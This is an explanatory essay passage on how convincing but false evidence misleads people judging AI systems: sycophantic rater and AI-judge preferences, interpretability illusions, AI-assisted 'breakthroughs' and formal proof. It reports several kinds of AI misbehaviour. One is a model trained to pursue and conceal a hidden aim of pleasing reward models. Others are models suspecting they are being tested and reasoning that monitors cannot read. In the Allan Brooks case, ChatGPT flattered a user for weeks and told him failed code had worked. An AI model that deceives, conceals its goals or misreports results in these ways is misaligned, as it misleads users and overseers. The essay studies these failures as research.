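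In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The HH-RLHF gap is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' results from the same data, because agreement can have a small effect that is still one of the larger ones if every feature's effect is small.

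Some cases are worse than the average. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement may therefore depend heavily on who the raters are and what a developer asks them to do. Even when raters choose well, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general if users in the data are usually right.

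Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. The share of answers that agreed when they shouldn't have ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models were close to zero, so a developer can train a model that almost never does this, at least on this test. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by seven percentage points on average. Newer models have since replaced all 14.

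Developers now also do much of their training on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Here the training reward can come close to the oracle reward, and it doesn't depend on whether a rater finds the answer convincing. Wen and colleagues rewarded their models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and people accepted wrong answers far less often than after the original training. In the reading task, the arguments were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "not sure".

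This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused much of the deception. It also shows a limit of automatic checking, which rewarded the reading model's answer but not its explanation. Training this way gives a model no direct incentive either to mislead people or to explain itself faithfully. The check also has to be thorough, since the reward that produced the misleading programs was automatic too but consisted of only two easy tests.

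### AI raters

Many questions have no automatic check, so developers increasingly use another AI model to judge the answers. These AI judges can favor the same kinds of answers as people without feeling anything, because they learn from text that people wrote and often from choices that people made. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that fake references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges. Researchers test for such weaknesses with pairs of answers. In one pair from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the correct answer is a plain statement that nothing in particular happens to a phone left charging past 100%, while the wrong one cites an academic paper as evidence that phones die.

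AI judges may even be more easily swayed by formatting than people are. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models strongly preferred answers with headings, bullet points and similar formatting to plain text with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only two people and 30 pairs, but the difference is large for most of the models.

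*BiasScope* (2026), which searched automatically for biases in AI judges, found the bias closest to a false feeling of insight. One small model, Qwen3-8B, tended to favour answers that included an explanation, even when the explanation added nothing of value, and answers that seemed more precise, even when the precision was false. People are similarly more satisfied with an explanation that contains irrelevant brain science.

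Developers can also accidentally create a bias when they tell an AI judge what to look for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 20 such sets of instructions and 20 opposite sets that played down the same values. The model agreed when it shouldn't have in 39.9% of cases with the original instructions and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The difference was small but was in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values they chose at random had mixed effects.

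*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers correct only one bias in a reward model, training reinforces the others more strongly. It lists several biases that remain in the best reward models, including preferences for overconfidence, agreement with the user and made-up supporting details. In the example with 16 answers, suppose half of the variance in clarity comes from confident wording and half from neat formatting. Selection then raises confidence and formatting by about 1.6 points each. If the developer stops formatting from affecting the score, accuracy rises by 1.0 point instead of 0.8, but confidence rises by 2.0 instead of 1.6.

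Some biases are also hard to separate from quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models favour the writing style of familiar AI models and concludes that no simple correction can remove this preference because style and content are too entangled.

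## Do interpretability tools produce convincing accounts that are false?

Interpretability tools examine the numbers inside a model, so confident wording should be less of a problem for researchers who use them than for raters, who see only what the model writes. But researchers still have to judge whether a tool's output makes sense, and several popular tools have given sensible-looking output for networks that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "interpretability illusions" for explanations that look valid but don't reflect the model's computation.

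In this evidence, people partly receive an explanation and partly find it themselves. The tool supplies a picture or a list of sentences, and the researcher usually works out what it means. The researcher can therefore have a false insight about a pattern that is real but reveals little about the model.

### Heat maps of a scrambled network

A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. Many methods calculate this from how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a network answers "bird" and the map highlights the bird, a viewer may naturally conclude that the network recognised the bird.

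In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a network's answer, depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the answer. The network could no longer recognise anything, so the maps should have changed completely. Maps from some methods did, but those from a method called guided backpropagation still traced the object's outline after most of the layers had become random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training.

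A map that outlines the bird looks right because the viewer knows that the bird is the important part of the picture. If the method outlines the bird whether or not the network can recognise one, the map is no evidence that the network has learned to recognise birds.

### One neuron, several meanings

A neuron, a single unit in a network, produces one number for each input. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often run thousands of sentences through the network, pick those that give the neuron its highest values, and look for what they have in common.

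In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences from one collection of text often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another collection could have an equally obvious and completely different one. As a hypothetical example, a neuron's top sentences might be about sports records when they come from an encyclopedia and about slamming doors when they come from novels. A researcher who used only the encyclopedia would conclude that the neuron detects sports, and would miss its response to slamming doors.

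Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the narrow range of sentences in each collection. Because of this, the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly may resemble each other even if the neuron responds to something much more complicated. A second collection can expose the mistake, but a researcher who is already convinced may not look for one.

Looking only at top examples also makes labels that are too broad seem right. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine testing a neuron that responds only to pets on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A common way to check a label is to show people the pictures that activate the neuron and ask whether the label fits. "Animal" fits all three pet pictures, so it gets the same perfect score as "pet". People would see the problem only if they also looked at the bear,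 the monkey and the flamingo, which are animals but don't activate the neuron.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels. They made correct labels too narrow in one test and too broad in the other, and checked whether the score fell. Only five of the 18 methods passed both tests.

Other recent work is more optimistic about neurons. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which helped convince many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model had seemed interpretable. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret.

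People can misinterpret a neuron even when it is easy to interpret, as happened with BERT. An interpretation is more persuasive when it predicts something. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire reports that automatically written descriptions of neurons predict how the neurons behave. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons selected partly from such descriptions to detect harmful text. These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

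### Features in an untrained network

Many researchers gave up on single neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each of the first network's activations by adding together just a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary it has learned. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as legal language or the city of Paris. An AI model usually labels a feature by reading passages that activate it and describing what they share. Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts which other passages activate the feature.

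In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had not been trained on any text. The features looked meaningful, and their descriptions scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models.

This is more surprising than the result for neurons, because here the descriptions had passed a prediction test. It probably happens because the text itself has structure. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Paris", and the label "Paris" will accurately predict when that feature is active. The label describes the feature correctly, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything about Paris. Researchers therefore need to ask which features appear only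 after training. Trained models do seem to have features that are more abstract.

Even in a trained model, the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on chance. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features from the same network.

### The right result by the wrong route

These tools only observe a network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes them from interventions, in which researchers change part of a network to find out what that part causes. In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. If the output changes to match the run they came from, the copied activations seem to hold the relevant information.

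*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an interpretability tool can produce a convincing but false account. Its example is a network with three internal units, A, B and C, whose output is 2B + C. Unit A copies the input, but nothing uses it. Unit B is always 0. Unit C also copies the input, so C alone determines the output, which always equals the input.

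A researcher suspects that a network stores its input in the sum A + B. She runs the network on an input of 1 and changes A + B from 1 to 5, the value it has for an input of 5. She leaves A − B at 1 and doesn't change C.

| | A | B | C | Output (2B + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input of 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input of 1, after the change | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output becomes 5, as she predicted, but C still holds 1. Her change has pushed B to a value it never normally has, and B strongly affects the output. She could discover this by copying the units one at a time. Copying A doesn't change the output, and neither does copying B, because B is 0 in both runs.

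Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov's definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also rule out explanations most researchers accept. They agreed that the examples were useful. The small network above still shows that an intervention can succeed without revealing the route the network normally uses.

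### Do experts believe these tools?

The four cases show that tools can produce false accounts, but an expert might recognize that they are false. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two common tools that chart how each factor affects a model's predictions. They observed 11 looking for typical problems in a model and its data, and surveyed 197. The participants trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

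Suppose a hospital enters 120 whenever nobody has measured a patient's blood pressure, and staff mostly skip the measurement in emergencies. A chart of a model's predicted risk of death against blood pressure will then show a jump at exactly 120. A data scientist who trusts the chart may think of a medical reason for the jump and never check how staff filled in the records.

These participants worked with tables of data and fairly simple charts, so the study is only indirect evidence about specialists who examine the insides of language models. Still, it gives reason to doubt that technical training is enough protection. Laypeople also feel they understand an AI even when its heat maps are too inaccurate to help them.

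### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that AI researchers should run their whole analysis on a system that they know lacks what they are looking for, and see whether they still find it. Its example is a search for where a version of BERT with random weights represents whether a film review is positive or negative. This network has no such representation, because it has never learned anything.

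The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the random network and averaged each layer's activations over the words of each sentence. They then identified the main ways in which these averages varied, and found that several were correlated with sentiment, with p-values below 0.05. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from the activations, and it did better than chance on sentences it hadn't trained on.

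The correlations result from the same mistake as the salmon finding. A researcher who checks 200 combinations of layer and direction should expect about ten to pass a 5% significance test by chance, and a standard correction would remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network gives each word its own numbers. Sentences containing "terrible" therefore have different average activations from sentences containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn which averages go with bad reviews. The information is in the activations, but its link to sentiment comes from training the probe, not from the network.

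The paper separates four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The finding depends on chance or on arbitrary choices in the analysis | Uncorrected correlations in random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A straight line as the account of a curved relationship |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different parts of a network that each seem to do the same job |
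| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe can detect sentiment, so the network is said to compute it |

The remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised networks and count how many score at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score as well or better) / (1 + number of random networks)

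With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it is 1/101, or about 0.01.

In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT detected sentiment far better than guessing. But their accuracy on each layer was statistically indistinguishable from that of probes on the same layer in 100 random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

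Comparing trained layers with random ones can also support a finding. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers the model first assigns to words already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The model had therefore learned something about geography, but comparing it only with guessing would have exaggerated how much its later layers contributed.

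The result for sentiment shows that the original evidence was much weaker than it looked, but it doesn't prove that BERT has no useful representation of sentiment. Averaging all the words in a sentence throws away their order, and the later layers showed an upward trend compared with the random networks, so a more sensitive test might have found a difference. The test takes fairly little compute, since researchers don't have to train the random networks, and some versions need only one extra run.

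### When two explanations fit equally well

Randomised networks can't solve the third problem, non-identifiability. Suppose a network passes a yes-or-no input to two components, A and B, which each copy it. The network outputs "yes" if either component does.

Researchers looking for a circuit, the part of a network that performs a task, often switch off everything else and check whether the network still performs the task. Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, and either one alone is enough to give the right answer every time. One team could switch off B and report that A does the job, while another could switch off A and report, with equally good evidence, that B does. Choosing the simpler explanation wouldn't settle which is right, because they are equally simple, and neither would repeating the test with more inputs.

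A different test does distinguish these explanations. If the input is "no" and a researcher forces A to "yes", the network answers "yes", but the explanation that mentions only B wrongly predicts "no". Forcing B to "yes" refutes the explanation that mentions only A in the same way. Only the explanation that includes both components fits both results.

The paper calls this overdetermination, because either component can produce the result alone. It is common in neural networks. Researchers sometimes remove a component that seems essential and find that the behaviour hardly changes, because other components make up for it. In large networks, they usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible explanations. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

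When tools only observe a model, many different patterns can predict the same data, a related problem that the paper calls underspecification. Researchers can reduce it by allowing only simple explanations, but more than one may still fit.

A researcher who has found the circuit through A has good reason to feel that it makes sense. The account is true except for its implication that A is necessary. A feeling of insight may reflect how well an explanation fits the known facts, but here a rival explanation fits them just as well, and the researcher may never think of it. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, which is honest but much less satisfying to read than a single mechanism.

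The paper's standards don't apply to exploratory work, where a tool only has to produce ideas worth testing.

### Predictions and planted secrets

Defenders of interpretability can reply that these are faults in particular methods, and that researchers found them by testing. Better tests can also show when an explanation is right. Biderman and colleagues argue that we should have more confidence in a theory when it correctly predicts data nobody has seen yet. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube almost 30 centimetres long, and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Others found the moth more than four decades later.

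With AI models, researchers can go further and train in the fact that a tool should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden aim of pleasing reward models. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), its training text included made-up research about 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

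Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim. The three with access to its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

This is stronger evidence than any number of plausible features, because the organisers knew the right answer and could tell if a team got it wrong. But it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, since the successful teams could also search the training data. In later work, AI agents investigated and succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the made-up research, but failed with one that wasn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders may mainly help investigators search for incriminating text.

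An audit like this also measures only the hit rate. To find the false positive rate, researchers would have to give auditors some models with nothing planted in them and count how often the auditors reported a hidden aim.

### Turning activations into sentences

The newest tools do more of the interpreting themselves. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, consists of two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match:

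share of variation recovered = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error of always guessing the average)

The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested began with a share of about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can get a high score without being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some versions of the tool produced increasingly garbled text as their scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the tool on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. The descriptions sound like insights into a model's thoughts partly because the tool was first trained to imitate guesses about those thoughts.

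During training, the descriptions got better at revealing facts the researchers knew the activations should contain, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. Meanwhile, the writing steadily got worse, so someone who chose the best-written version could have ended up with one of the less informative ones.

Researchers find many false claims in the descriptions when they compare them with the text the model was reading, and training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. Broad themes are right more often than details such as names and quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby words. But these patterns come from claims about the text, and nobody knows whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which researchers care about most.

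Another check is to intervene on the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", the description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

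The most convincing check on the descriptions came from outside the model, in its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian long before it wrote anything in Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with answers still in the original language.

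Sometimes nothing outside the model can settle the question. Developers want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because it might then behave differently. The tool's descriptions mentioned such a suspicion in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests. On 10 of 16 real tests, they mentioned it in more than 5% of cases. The model never voiced a suspicion on seven of those 10. More realistic versions of the tests tended to produce fewer mentions, as we would expect if the tool was detecting real suspicion. But on a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, so a low figure can't establish that a model has no suspicions.

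Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent repeat the audit of the model with the hidden aim. Agents with the new tool could find the aim without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The tool did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found. Its results also depended on which layer the researchers examined, since versions trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The researchers had adjusted the scoring rules to credit evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because the earlier rules undervalued such evidence, but it may have favoured the new tool.

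Other tools read out single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The new version discards groups of activations that give poor results and filters out spurious words. Filtering could make almost any list look more sensible, so the better evidence for the new version is that it more reliably identified the intermediate steps the model used in its reasoning.

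### Anthropic's change of priorities

Interpretability teams have started to judge their tools more by what the tools can do. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress empirically (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model down into interpretable parts. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour during training and deployment.

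One reason for the change is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to use, improve and evaluate monitors that read activations. It also makes the monitors' mistakes harder to catch, because researchers have less written reasoning to check the monitors' output against.

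## How can people tell a real AI-assisted discovery from one that only feels real?

Researchers who study a network can at least change it and see what happens, but someone who has worked out a new theory with a chatbot may have only the chatbot's opinion to test it against. In 2025, a growing number of people came to believe after long conversations with chatbots that they had made a scientific breakthrough. Their ideas came partly from themselves and partly from the chatbot, which turned their hunches into equations and code. In 2026, AI also made some real and famous discoveries, so a chatbot's involvement is no longer enough reason to dismiss a claim.

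### Fifty reality checks

One well-documented case is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. The New York Times analysed his whole chat history for a 2025 investigation, republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks had asked ChatGPT to explain pi. When the conversation moved on to physics, he remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, which ChatGPT called "incredibly insightful". Over three weeks and 300 hours, the remark grew into a theory that numbers emerge over time, which ChatGPT said could break the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks wrote to warn security agencies.

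He had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real. It reassured him every time. Those reassurances would be strong evidence if the chatbot had been likely to object to a bad theory. But if it is equally likely to approve a right theory and a wrong one, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, and asking again adds no evidence.

Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack the encryption, and when they failed, it told him they had worked. He knew the result only from the chatbot, though the test must have looked to him like an outside check. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the newspaper, said it mixed up the technical and everyday meanings of words. He added that long, polished replies with numbered lists make such material look rigorous.

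Brooks finally described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. He got a different answer because he had presented the whole claim at once in a new conversation, not simply because Gemini was better at judging the theory. When the reporters gave versions of Gemini and Claude excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation, both responded with similar encouragement.

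A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode, but Brooks's therapist didn't think he was psychotic. A feeling of insight was not all that kept him going, because ChatGPT also offered flattery, the prospect of riches and a sense of emergency. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI. His story has helped at least one other person, a man who believed he had to rescue his chatbot until he read about Brooks and recognised himself (Michigan Public, 2026).

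### Three checks and their critics

In September 2025 a researcher writing as eggsyntax addressed people in this position on LessWrong, an online forum. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* recommends three steps:

1. Give a written summary to a different AI model with no memory of the earlier conversations, and ask for a critical assessment. Don't say whose work it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
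2. Turn the idea into a specific, measurable prediction that other theories don't make. Publicly record the prediction, then run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, and ask other people for feedback.

The post warns against showing a critical assessment to the original chatbot, which may argue it away.

The first step works better for rejecting ideas than for confirming them. Suppose one claimed breakthrough in 1,000 is real, and a fresh model approves 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would correctly reject about 900, saving the people who made them further work. But it would also approve about 101, of which only about one would be real.

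Readers of the post found that some models of the time were much worse than others at judging ideas. One reader submitted his own half-serious essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, while Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to his own opinion. Newer models may be stricter, but a person with a false breakthrough can still try several models and believe the most favourable review.

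Charlie Steiner, another reader, objected to the second step because it doesn't fit a lot of good science, such as collecting observations, building instruments and finding simpler explanations of known results. He would ask whether people know the current state of the field, and whether they have done the hard work that would make their idea useful to other scientists. This is a fairer description of science, but it is harder for people to apply to themselves, and Brooks might well have thought he passed. eggsyntax replied that if the post admitted exceptions, the people who most needed the test would assume they were exceptions.

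Other readers pointed out that a result can be new and correct but of no interest to anyone. One reader's example was "There are 20 people in this classroom," a testable claim that nobody has published before.

One reader once thought he had solved P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. He had found a clever way to turn hard logic puzzles into easy ones, and marvelled at how simple they became. He later realised that the easy puzzles were not equivalent to the originals, and that converting their solutions back was as hard as solving the originals.

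### What a machine-checked proof settles

In October 2026 an OpenAI model made a real discovery about the same kind of logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, the solver has to set n switches to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs time that grows exponentially with n, even if some are much faster than trying everything. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the model refuted this, and its proof came with a computer-checked version in the language Lean. Researchers had trusted the hypothesis enough to base many other results on it, so the proof contradicted what had seemed right to experts.

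To use Lean, someone first writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language. For example, "n is even" might mean that n = k + k for some whole number k. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author takes a = k + k and b = m + m, and shows that

a + b = (k + m) + (k + m)

A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic and arithmetic. Apart from rare software faults, it rejects any proof with an invalid step, however elegant the argument or confident its author. The reader with the P versus NP idea would have got stuck when he had to prove in Lean that his easy puzzles were equivalent to the hard ones.

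The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone's definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the proof would be trivial, since every even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept it. Authors can also add assumptions or leave a placeholder where a step is missing, so a reader should use Lean to list everything the proof relies on. It also matters who runs the check, because a chatbot's statement that Lean has accepted a proof is no more reliable than ChatGPT's statement that it had broken the encryption.

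People must also judge whether the theorem answers the question they care about. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it, and the official prize rules allow such a force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao described on his blog. Lean can confirm either theorem, but people have to judge which is more informative about real fluids.

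Even so, the check leaves people with much less to judge, because a formal statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and experts can read them line by line.

### Research ideas before and after the work

In most sciences the outside check is an experiment, but people often have to choose between ideas before anyone has run one. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well experts make that choice. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored research ideas about language models, some written by other experts and the rest by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the reviewers preferred the AI's ideas.

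Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers spent about 100 hours each on average, and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Finally, 58 reviewers scored the resulting papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores ran from 1 to 10.

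| | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the AI's ideas higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, but lower on every measure afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more. The final gap was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the study doesn't establish that the AI's ideas were worse. It does show that the reviewers' initial preference for them poorly predicted how the projects would turn out. The AI ideas that seemed most exciting beforehand even tended to seem less exciting afterwards, though 24 ideas are too few to support a firm conclusion about this.

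The first reviewers often assumed that an idea would work. One called an AI idea exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that some methods barely helped, needed too much computing power or had been compared only with weak alternatives.

Some AI ideas also included work that researchers didn't have the resources to do. One had seemed exciting partly because it involved native speakers judging a model's answers. The researcher used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer counted this as a weakness. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the result.

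Unlike the writers who cooled on their own aha ideas after six months, these reviewers had new evidence.

All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI agent is now very old. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a stronger one. The closest later work is *IdeaTaste* (2026), in which six newer models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. Experts who didn't know the source rated the AI proposals below papers that people published in 2026. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success, so the AI's weakness was again in whether the ideas would work. But nobody carried out the proposals, and the comparison favoured the human papers because the researchers had already done the work and dropped whatever failed.

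AI does better when it can test its own ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on a test the agents hadn't used. Success was measured by scores on public benchmarks, so it didn't depend on whether anyone found the methods convincing.

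### Can experts recognise a good idea in advance?

Much research on AI safety has no such benchmark, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can at least choose between research proposals as experts do. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and rated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of two others who had not taken part in that discussion.

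| Researcher's confidence | Others agreed, before discussion | Others agreed, after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |

Guessing would produce about 50% agreement. Before the discussions, even strongly confident researchers agreed with a colleague not much more often than chance. Afterwards, strong confidence was a better sign of agreement, although the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. Agreement didn't rise overall, so the discussions seem mainly to have changed which judgements people felt sure about. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal.

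For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had clearly preferred one. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. The others did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little.

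A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and information. A bigger limitation is that nobody carried out these proposals either. The test measures agreement with experts, so a model with a perfect score would share their mistakes. In the study by Si and colleagues, the experts had preferred ideas that later disappointed.

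### Discovery without understanding

Even when a result is certainly true, scientists may overestimate how well they understand it. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett made this argument in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They argue that science could produce more results but less understanding if scientists rely on AI to summarise the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data or judge other scientists' work. Scientists who do so risk three illusions. They may think that they understand a subject more deeply than they do, that they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, and that AI has no point of view when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

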